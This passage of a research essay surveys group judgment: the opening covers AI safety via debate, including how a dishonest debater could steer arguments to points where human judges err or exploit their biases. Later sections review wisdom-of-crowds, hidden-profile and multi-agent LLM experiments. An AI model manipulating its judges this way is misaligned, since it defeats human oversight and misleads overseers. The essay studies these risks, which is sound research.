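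In a freer debate, the defender could reply that 7 times 13 is 91, and the judge would see her mistake. The mistakes that matter are therefore those that even the best available reply doesn't correct, and there will be some. Barnes and Christiano found that the two debaters' estimates often differed so little that a judge needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to rule for the honest side. They thought this was probably an unrealistic requirement.

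If a judge is wrong about 2% of leaves and debates end on random leaves, 2% of the verdicts are wrong. A jury may also misread 2% of its cases, and its error rate stays at that level because nobody chooses the cases to exploit its mistakes. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to a leaf the judge gets wrong, all the verdicts can be wrong.

Steering of this kind is a form of judge hacking. The debater doesn't need a theory of human psychology to do it, since training rewards whatever wins. Carro and colleagues note that people often rely on prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that an advanced system could learn to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that a side that deliberately triggers a bias can shift verdicts in its favour. It suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately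 before they rule. Such checklists have made different judges' verdicts more alike, which helps if the judges used to make careless mistakes but could also lead them to share more mistakes.

### Rules that allow for human error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for rules that would work even if the judge makes systematic mistakes. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The challenger may therefore overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that holds up under every possible set of errors of that size.

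If ε is 1%, the challenger may overrule the judge on one number out of a hundred. The defender can no longer win by claiming that there are exactly 25 primes up to 100, because changing one answer changes the total. It can still win by claiming that there are at most 30.

The difficulty is that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters can steer towards strange questions on which people are wrong most of the time. Irving therefore proposes saving a copy of the challenger at the start of the debate. For any question, the copy outputs whether the challenger would overrule the judge's answer. The organisers test it on a sample of ordinary questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often. They reset it after each question so that it cannot adapt its answers to the course of the debate. Irving acknowledges that the copy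 would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and he is unsure what the rule achieves if the debaters' computing power is limited.

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. For example, suppose a judge always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so the challenger could overrule all of them without exceeding its limit, and the judge's knowledge would be useless. Dai asked whether this assumes that the challenger chooses its set after seeing the question. Irving's procedure does save the copy after the challenger sees the question.

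Irving replied only to the first objection. He said that larger teams of experts who take more time can sometimes give better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives an idea of ε. Where that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this method "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on what still allows useful work. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude, because tired people make fairly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones in a particular direction.

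### The case for a jury

A different response is to replace the single judge with a diverse jury, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue might limit judge hacking. The steering example shows how this could work. If three judges are each wrong on 2% of leaves, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on only about 0.12% of random leaves. If all three are wrong on the same leaves, the error rate stays at 2%.

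A debater who steers the argument needs only one leaf on which most judges are wrong. In an argument with a thousand leaves, a single judge would be wrong on about twenty, and a majority of three independent judges on about one. The jury makes the debater's search much harder. But in an argument with a hundred thousand leaves, the majority would still be wrong on about 120, and a capable debater may find one of them.

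Suppose instead that a quarter of the 2% of leaves each judge gets wrong are the same for every judge. Then a jury of any size will get five leaves in every thousand wrong because of these shared mistakes. The effective number of judges, calculated earlier from their error correlation, doesn't measure this risk, because it describes votes on ordinary questions, not ones an opponent has selected. A lawyer, a chemist and an accountant may disagree about most things, but if all three trust a forged document with an official stamp, a debater can mislead them all by steering the argument to that document.

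## Experiments: seeing other people's estimates

In the models described earlier, people who see only one another's answers can end up in a cascade or let a popular leader pull their average away from the truth. To test what people actually do, experimenters ask participants to answer a factual question alone, then show them other people's answers without any reasons and let them change their own.

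### Less spread, more confidence

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two of the questions, all twelve estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. The researchers paid for every estimate within 40% of the truth, paid more for closer ones, and paid nothing for agreement.

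Many students got the order of magnitude wrong. There were 198 murders, but the first estimates averaged 838 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by its geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives huge guesses less weight. The geometric mean for the murders was 174.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply. The error of the geometric mean fell only slightly, mainly when students saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this small gain to the plain average usually being too high and the geometric mean too low, so that seeing the plain average drew estimates up towards the truth. Students' confidence also rose more than it did when they answered five times without seeing anyone else's estimates.

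The truth also ended up nearer the edge of each group's range. Suppose twelve experts give estimates from 50 to 400 when the truth is 198, and after discussion their estimates run from 150 to 190. Their average may be no worse than before, but a minister who assumes that the truth lies within the range of expert opinion would now be wrong.

The groups did not become less accurate, although the word "undermine" in the title suggests that they did. Lorenz and colleagues call a crowd wise if its average is close to the truth while its members' estimates are widely scattered. By that definition, a group whose members all learned the exact answer would no longer show the effect. The diversity prediction theorem implies that the students' estimates improved on average, because if the spread falls and the squared error of the group's average stays the same, the members' average squared error must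 have fallen. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) notes that a reanalysis by Farrell confirmed this in the Zurich data. The group's average, however, improved little or not at all, and the narrower spread no longer showed outsiders how uncertain the group was.

*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* found a similar gain for individuals in groups of six. When people estimated proportions, their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers. Seeing the answers a second time reduced it only slightly more, to 9.8.

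### Who revises, and by how much

Seeing other people's estimates can also improve the group's average. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports this result from a larger experiment, which Becker's dissertation describes in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them questions such as how many calories a plate of food contained. Most participants belonged to networks of forty. They made a first estimate, then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to and revised their own. In half the networks everyone had the same number of links, while in the rest one randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else. A control group revised twice without seeing other people's answers.

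| | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| No central person | down 10% | down 12% |
| Central person's estimate pulled towards the truth | down 43% | down 48% |
| Central person's estimate pulled away from the truth | up 19% | up 32% |
| No contact (control) | no significant change | no significant change |

After people in the networks without a centre saw others' estimates, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual's error by 23%. The group's average also became more accurate.

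The mean improved because accurate people revised their estimates less than others did. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 140 and 150, so their mean is 130. If all three move halfway to the mean, it stays at 130. If the accurate person moves only 10% of the way and the other two move 50%, the estimates become 103, 135 and 140, and the mean falls to 126, which is closer to the truth.

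| | Estimate before | After, if the accurate person revises least | After, if the accurate person revises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate person | 100 | 103 | 115 |
| Second person | 140 | 135 | 139 |
| Third person | 150 | 140 | 148 |
| Mean | 130 | 126 | 134 |

In the last column, the accurate person moves 50% of the way and the others 10%, and the group gets worse. The estimates become more alike in both cases, so the group can't judge from growing agreement whether it is getting closer to the truth. Even when the group improves, its best member ends up slightly less accurate than she began.

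In the experiment, people with larger errors did make larger revisions. This was partly to be expected, because people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours' estimates and have further to move. Becker allowed for this distance and still found a correlation of 0.25 between a person's error and the size of their revision. In networks without a centre, the groups where this tendency was strongest improved most.

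In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja propose using this tendency to get better estimates from a crowd. They had found it in the Zurich data too. Becker also ran simulations based on those data and concluded that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the kind of improvement he and his colleagues found.

*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) examines whether intellectual humility makes networks wiser. It defines humility as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being willing to revise one's beliefs and valuing other people's opinions. In the three-person example, the group's estimate improves if the two people who are wrong are the most willing to revise, and worsens if the accurate person is.

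### Following the person at the centre

In networks with a central person, the group's mean moved towards that person's first estimate, and accuracy did not reliably change on average. Whether the group improved depended less on how accurate the central person was than on whether their estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further from the truth than the group is, but still pulls the mean towards the truth.

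Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two described above. They argued that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. When a few people guess absurdly high, giving one person extra influence can help, because that person is unlikely to be one of the high guessers.

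Suppose the true answer is 100. Nine people guess it correctly and a tenth guesses 2,000, so their average is 290. Now suppose the group centralises around one randomly chosen person, so that its estimate is one-third that person's guess and two-thirds the average. There is a 90% chance that the person guessed 100, which lowers the estimate to 227, and a 10% chance that they guessed 2,000, which raises it to 860. Centralisation therefore usually brings this group closer to the truth, but the average error is 190 with or without it. In their theory, Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often a centralised group does better, and they acknowledge that other measures of success can change the result.

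In the experimental data, more centralised influence was associated with smaller errors when the first estimates had a long tail of high guesses, and with larger errors when they didn't. In this comparison, Almaatouq and colleagues treated a group's average before any contact as its least centralised estimate. A group worried about wild guesses can also use the median, which is simpler than relying on a dominant member. The median of the ten guesses above is 100.

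Evidence from financial forecasting is less favourable to social influence. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a study by Zhi Da and Xing Huang of Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. The users' consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when they could see one another's estimates, and 64% of the time when they couldn't. Huang blamed herding. The result may differ from that of the network experiment because Becker's participants all made an estimate before they saw anyone else's, whereas a forecaster who starts by reading other people's estimates may never form her own opinion.

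### Crowds from one party

Becker, Porter and Centola (*The wisdom of partisan crowds*, 2019) tested a case where influence seemed likely to do harm. Theories of political polarisation imply that people who share a bias and see only one another's answers will become more extreme and less accurate. Strong partisans also tend to respond less to other people's answers. If the most biased people are the most stubborn, a group should behave like the three people in the last column of the table, whose mean moved from 130 to 134.

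In two online experiments, people answered factual questions known to provoke partisan bias, before and after seeing the estimates of others in their own party. Their answers became more accurate. The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that the two parties' answers also moved closer together, although the parties had no contact with each other.

Suppose the truth is 100, one party's estimates are 100, 140 and 150, and the other's are 100, 60 and 50. If the accurate person in each party revises least, at the rates used above, the first party's mean falls from 130 to 126 and the second's rises from 70 to 74. The gap between them narrows from 60 to 52 because both means move towards the truth.

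The finding doesn't show that social media in general is harmless. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Centola credits "properly designed" networks with the improvement. Participants saw numerical estimates without the anger, arguments and selected news that usually accompany political claims. The result also doesn't contradict group polarisation, which researchers have mostly studied in groups that talk. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* says that researchers still lack a general theory of partisan crowds, partly because it is hard to separate the effect of limited contact between camps from the effect of their opposing views. It uses simulations based on measured behaviour to separate the two.

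### Why yes-or-no questions are different

People who disagree about a number can settle on one in between, but people voting guilty or not guilty have no middle option. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) argues that seeing other people's votes therefore tends to enlarge whatever majority a group starts with. People who learn they are in the minority have a reason to switch, while those in the majority have little.

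Suppose twelve people in a group of twenty are wrong and eight are right. If members of the minority switch 25% of the time and members of the majority 5% of the time, an average of 2 people leave the right side and 0.6 leave the wrong side, so the wrong majority grows from 12 to 13.4. It would shrink only if members of the minority were less than one and a half times as likely to switch as members of the majority.

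Becker, Guilbeault and Smith tested this with sixty groups of twenty. They asked, for example, whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants voted, saw how the others had voted, then voted again.

| First majority | Groups | Share of right votes rose | Fell | Stayed the same | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | up 9.3 points |
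| Wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | down 6.3 points |
| Evenly split | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Across the 59 groups that began with a majority, the share of right votes rose by about 2.4 percentage points on average. If the questions had been hard enough that more than about 60% of the groups started with a wrong majority, changes of the same size would have lowered the average share.

People who were wrong switched more often than people who were right, 21% of the time against 13%. Part of this difference may only show that people in a minority switch more, since right answers were more often the majority view. A difference of this kind was enough to correct groups making numerical estimates, but here it did not correct most of the groups that began with a wrong majority.

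If a group decides by simple majority, enlarging the majority doesn't change the decision but makes it look stronger. Under stricter voting rules, a larger majority can change the outcome. In one group, 53% of members first chose the wrong answer, and 74% chose it after seeing the votes. Under a two-thirds rule, the group would have adopted that answer only after seeing the votes.

Exchanging numbers before voting doesn't reliably prevent this. In the earlier example, three people estimated 100, 140 and 150, and the truth was 100. If they vote on whether the number is above 110, two of the three wrongly say yes. If the accurate person then moves 10% of the way to the mean in each round and the others move 50%, they eventually agree on about 113. The mean's error has fallen from 30 to 13, but now all three say yes. If the question had been whether the number is above 120, the same revisions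 would have led all three to the right answer.

Becker and colleagues generalize this into the rule that the majority shrinks only if the threshold lies between the group's opening median and its final mean, which are 140 and 113 here. They applied hypothetical thresholds to three earlier sets of experiments, including one in which participants could also chat. The rule correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases. In one trial, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their mean estimate rose from 435 to 466, slightly closer to the truth, but the share who put the meal below 600 also rose, from 74% to 84%.

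Becker and colleagues advise groups that must vote to vote independently. If a group can choose its procedure, they recommend that it discuss the underlying number and act on the average estimate. For example, a manager deciding whether to build software or buy it would ask the team what building it would cost, instead of letting them debate the choice itself.

Many important decisions are choices between options, so there are no numbers to average. A jury convicts or acquits, and the judge of an AI debate picks one of two answers. If the judges on a panel see one another's votes before they rule, a narrow majority may become nearly unanimous without any new reason to trust it. Recording each judge's vote before the exchange would show how divided they were.

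### Votes without evidence

In most of these experiments, participants could not learn why others gave their answers, so a group could improve only by changing how much weight each opinion received. People who only average their estimates cannot reach an answer outside the range of their first guesses, so if everyone starts too low, the group stays too low.

The three members of the A/B group, who all wrongly prefer B, would learn nothing from seeing one another's votes. If they reacted as the Zurich students did, they would become more confident in the worse option. These experiments also can't measure how far a group falls short of the pooled-information answer, because the researchers didn't know what evidence each estimate was based on.

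Becker and colleagues accept that a persuasive argument or new evidence could let a minority overturn a majority, but they expect this to be the exception. Their experiment could not test that, because a participant who knew the right answer could not show the others why it was right.

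## Experiments: groups whose evidence is split among the members

Group members who talk can share their evidence as well as their votes. To test whether they do, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, controlled which evidence each member received. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had sixteen attributes, such as a grade average or a policy on dormitory visits, which other students had rated as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and four negative ones, while B and C each had four positive and four negative.

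In some groups, every student read the full descriptions. In the rest, each student read all of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, and no two members of a group read the same two. This is the A/B problem on a larger scale. In one version, B looked best to all four members, and in another, B looked best to two and C to the other two. All the students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might have read different facts. They handed the descriptions back before they talked.

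| What the members had read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Split evidence, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Split evidence, favouring B for two members and C for two | 21% | 12% |

When everyone had all the facts, groups chose A more often than their average member had before the discussion. When the evidence was split among the members, groups did no better than their average member. Pooling their information would have led them to A every time, but they chose it far less often.

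A vote before the discussion would have produced almost the same decisions. In 47 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, one candidate started with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. Seven groups with split evidence chose A, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start. After the discussion, students with split evidence remembered more of the winner's positive attributes, most of which they had read beforehand, but hardly any more of the negative ones, which other members could have told them.

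In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether different tastes in presidents could explain the students' choices. They gave every characteristic a fixed rating and paid people to find the best candidate. This made people's preferences much more alike, but their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with split evidence were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. They also mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) studied information sharing in teams more broadly, combining 72 studies with 4,795 groups and 17,279 people. Teams that shared more information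 performed better under every condition examined. This doesn't prove that sharing improved performance, since capable teams may also talk more, but the experiments with hidden profiles also suggest that sharing helps.

### Shared facts have more chances to come up

Stasser and Titus suggested that unshared facts could lose out by chance alone. Four people can mention a fact that all four know, but only one can mention a fact that she alone knows. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it comes up is

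1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where n is the number of people who know it. If p is 0.3, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. In the version where everyone's evidence favours B, this is enough to distort the discussion.

| | Number of facts | Known to | Expected number mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's positive attributes | 8 | one member each | 2.4 |
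| A's negative attributes | 4 | everyone | 3.0 |
| B's positive attributes | 4 | everyone | 3.0 |
| B's negative attributes | 4, one of them read by each member | one member each | 1.2 |

The discussion makes B look better than A, even though nobody tried to promote B. If the group counts the positive and negative facts it hears, A comes out ahead only if each member mentions at least about two-thirds of what she knows. The imbalance is worse in larger groups. With ten members, a fact known to everyone would come up 97% of the time, while a fact known to one member would still come up only 30% of the time.

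In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half of the information to every member and divided the rest among them. The groups talked mostly about the shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Repeating what everyone knows may therefore do harm mainly by taking up time the group could have used to discuss new information.

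### Agreeing too soon

A group may also skip the evidence and negotiate from its members' first preferences. In a hidden profile almost everyone starts out preferring a wrong option, so a quick compromise will probably be wrong too. Stasser and Titus found that the candidate with the most initial support usually won. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a discussion dominated by shared facts would favour the same candidate.

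If early agreement is the problem, groups that start out divided should do better. The second split in Stasser and Titus's experiment was meant to create such groups, but it didn't help, partly because many students didn't form the preferences their evidence was designed to produce. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006) solved this problem by first asking people for their preferences and then using the answers to form the groups.

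Their students acted as an airline committee choosing one of four pilots. The best candidate had seven positive attributes and three negative ones, and each of the others had four positive and six negative. But each member read only three positive and three negative attributes for the best candidate, and four positive and two negative for each of the others. With four candidates, the three members of a group could each prefer a different one and all be wrong.

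| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and nobody is right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has read everything | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row shows what disagreement can do by itself. In those groups the average member, the best member and a vote before discussion were always wrong, so the groups that succeeded did so because of the discussion. But the difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant. The larger gain, in groups where one member was right, also calls for caution because the researchers couldn't assign anyone to prefer the best candidate, and the people who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

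Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the unanimous groups mentioned no facts. Its members named their favourite, saw that they agreed and finished, much as Ding and Pivato's model predicts for people who see no reason to explain themselves. Whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other made no difference to the decisions.

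### Hearing the facts and keeping the first opinion

Even a group that exchanges every fact can fail if its members don't give the new facts enough weight. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested two possible reasons. People may give more weight to shared facts because others confirm them, or they may discount facts that contradict the opinion they already hold.

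In their first experiment, students read about three candidates for a professorship and chose one. They then read a transcript of an imaginary discussion in which they and two colleagues mentioned every fact. The full evidence favoured candidate A. The colleagues confirmed each fact they also had, and these facts mostly supported candidate B.

After reading everything, 58% of the students whose first evidence had favoured B still chose B, and 58% of those whose first evidence had favoured C still chose C, although the confirmed facts supported B. People therefore held on to their first choice just as often when their colleagues' confirmations supported somebody else, so they don't need such confirmation to stick with a wrong answer. Confirmation may still have an effect, and Faulmüller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged a fact to be more accurate and relevant after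 others had confirmed it.

The second experiment replaced the imaginary conversation with plain lists of facts. Some people read one list, stated a preference and then received the two lists their colleagues would have held. Others received the same three lists at once and chose only after reading them.

| How people received the evidence | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One list, a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of individuals |
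| All three lists before any choice | 78% of individuals |
| One complete list without repetitions | 87% of individuals |
| One list each, a first choice, then a group discussion | 7% of groups |

The people in the first two rows ended up with identical information. Both groups also saw the shared facts repeated across the lists, so that repetition can't explain the gap between them. The difference was that some people had made up their minds from a misleading part of the evidence, and most of them didn't change their minds when they saw the rest. The label on the first list may have contributed a little, since it presented the list to these people as their own information.

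How much this habit harms a group depends on how the group decides. Suppose three people exchange everything and each ends up right with probability 0.25. If they take a majority vote, they are right with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. If one person who is right can always convince the others, they are right with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. In the pilot experiment, a lone member who started out right prevailed in 62% of cases, which suggests that real groups fall somewhere in between. Only one of Faulmüller and colleagues' fifteen actual groups succeeded, a lower rate than either calculation gives. But fifteen groups are too few to show how much of the failure came from facts that nobody mentioned and how much from facts that nobody took seriously.

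Competition can make people even more stubborn. Toma and Butera compared cooperating and competing group members in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, and Faulmüller and colleagues report that the competitors were more reluctant to find fault with their first preferences. People who want a particular outcome add to these problems when they deliberately conceal information, but all the failures described so far can occur without such concealment.

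### What else helps

These findings suggest that people should wait to form a preference until they have seen all the evidence. In Faulmüller and colleagues' study, people who waited were right 78% of the time instead of 25%, though they worked alone with written lists. Members of a real group usually can't avoid forming an opinion before the meeting, because they have already read their share of the evidence.

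It also helps if people know who is likely to know what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave each member of a group extra clues about a different suspect in a murder mystery. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew who had the extra clues about which suspect. Members can then ask the right person directly, and a person who knows something the others don't has a reason to think it matters.

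Assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the favourite option has had mixed results. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the question freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related procedure, in which members act as advocates for the options. They found that groups discussed more information, both shared and unshared. But according to Faulmüller and colleagues, the groups' decisions did not improve, which is what we would expect if people hear the new facts but discount them.

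### Groups of language models

Developers increasingly have several LLM agents, each with its own sources of information, work on a problem together. Li, Naito and Shirado tested such groups in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), using HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four agents must choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The bridge and the tunnel are therefore unsafe, and the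 right answer is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as trails. No agent alone knows enough to rule out West City or East Town.

The researchers wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments with people. They also had the model GPT-4.1 write 200 more, and kept 57. To pass, a task had to be answered correctly by GPT-4.1 agents at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share and hadn't yet talked. Agents therefore usually start out wrong, but the selection doesn't determine what happens when they talk.

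Before discussion, the agents' average accuracy ranged from 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Discussion usually helped, but across fifteen models, groups were still right only 30.1% of the time afterward, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

The effect of discussion varied greatly between models. It raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Pro groups from 22% to 67%, compared with 98% for a single agent given all the evidence, but barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5-Nano groups. Models that reasoned better alone didn't necessarily do better in groups. For example, versions of GPT-5 did not clearly outperform the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini. All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, and groups of those newer models may do better or worse.

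Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 11% of the time after five rounds of messages, 23% after fifteen and 13% after twenty. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed by group size.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three tasks from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. In a further test on eighteen tasks, the researchers attached each agent's complete information to its first message instead of relying on the agents to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which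 showed that the agents could use the facts once they had them.

A milder intervention worked almost as well. In each of two rounds, every agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, the agents summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts. On the same eighteen tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 73%. The gains may be smaller on other tasks, since on a larger set of 58, GPT-4.1 groups of four were right 32% of the time without any intervention.

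Adding a dissenter had less consistent effects. On three tasks, instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to oppose the others raised accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%. The Gemini groups were already sharing the information they needed, so an agent instructed to object could only hinder them. This dissent also differed from that in the pilot experiment, where members really did prefer different candidates.

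### Choosing whom to ask, and for what

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chairs groups of LLM agents, deciding after every message who should speak next. The controller doesn't answer the question or supply any evidence. After each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each answer, and the system calculates how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also estimates whether the last message added anything new, and warns if the group becomes confident early without much new evidence.

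The controller then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, or, if it has said little, contribute evidence. The first two requests go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. The other two go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is the most likely to have facts left to share. The A/B group needs a request for a new fact, because everyone agrees and nobody has mentioned A's merits.

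Before making a request, the system simulates the outcome of each available request and compares the results. If the controller's choice is too much worse than the best alternative, the system replaces it. Babu and colleagues prove that in any given round, the difference has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of staying within a limit set from earlier discussions. But the score used in this comparison measures confidence, agreement, new evidence and brevity, not whether the answer is correct, so a group that becomes confidently wrong could still score well. The simulations also require running the agents several times for each message the group keeps.

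Babu and colleagues tested the method with twelve models on tasks like those in HiddenBench. They report that it was more accurate and used communication more efficiently than fixed turns or unstructured discussion. In some cases it outperformed groups in which every agent had all the evidence from the start. So agents with all the facts don't always make the best use of them, and a well-run discussion may improve agents' reasoning as well as their information.

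### Do people and models fail for the same reasons?

Li and colleagues gave their three handmade tasks to groups of people as well as to GPT-4.1.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helps both people and GPT-4.1 agents, but groups with split evidence still do well below what one member could do with all of it. People closed a little over half of that gap, and GPT-4.1 agents closed less than a third. Both kinds of group often settled on the option that the shared facts supported.

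LLM agents and people may fail for different reasons. Most of the agents' failures disappeared when the researchers gave them every fact, but in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who had already made a choice stayed wrong even after receiving every fact. This suggests that the agents mainly fail to bring facts out, while people also discount the facts they receive. People may also forget facts, because they usually have to hand back their notes before the discussion. In Consilience, by contrast, an agent's private evidence is part of the text it works from whenever it writes a message.

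But the tasks differed as well as the participants. A flooded bridge rules out a destination, and anyone who hears about it can see why. A professor's helpfulness has to be weighed against other qualities, which leaves more room for a first impression to affect the result. People might change their minds more readily about the bridge, and LLM agents less readily about the professor. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let people and models choose from the same partial evidence, then give both the rest.

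## Experiments and public forums: when the better argument wins and when groups polarise

People who have the same facts can still reason badly from them. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known puzzle that shows this. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

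Most people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't say that an even number needs a vowel. The answer is demonstrable, since anyone who understands it can explain it to the others in a few sentences.

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier note in *Reasoning as a social competence* that only about 10% of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one case and from 20% to 63% in another. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", because if one member understands the problem, the whole group ends up with the right answer.

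### Arguments or confidence?

A group member who has the right answer may persuade the others because she explains it well, or because she sounds the most certain. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these two effects. They gave 42 students three short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. After answering each puzzle, the students read an earlier participant's justification, printed so that tone of voice could not signal confidence and without phrases such as "it's obvious". In 40 cases, a student who was wrong read an argument for the right answer, and 18 of them led the student to switch. In 35 cases, a student who was right read an argument for the wrong answer, and nobody switched.

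A second puzzle allowed a stricter test. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it cannot be determined. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 39% changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right answer. The more confident half changed their minds as often as the less confident half. None of the 19 people who were right at first changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

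Trouche and colleagues then changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was misled, so the soundness of the arguments, not their phrasing, had persuaded people earlier.

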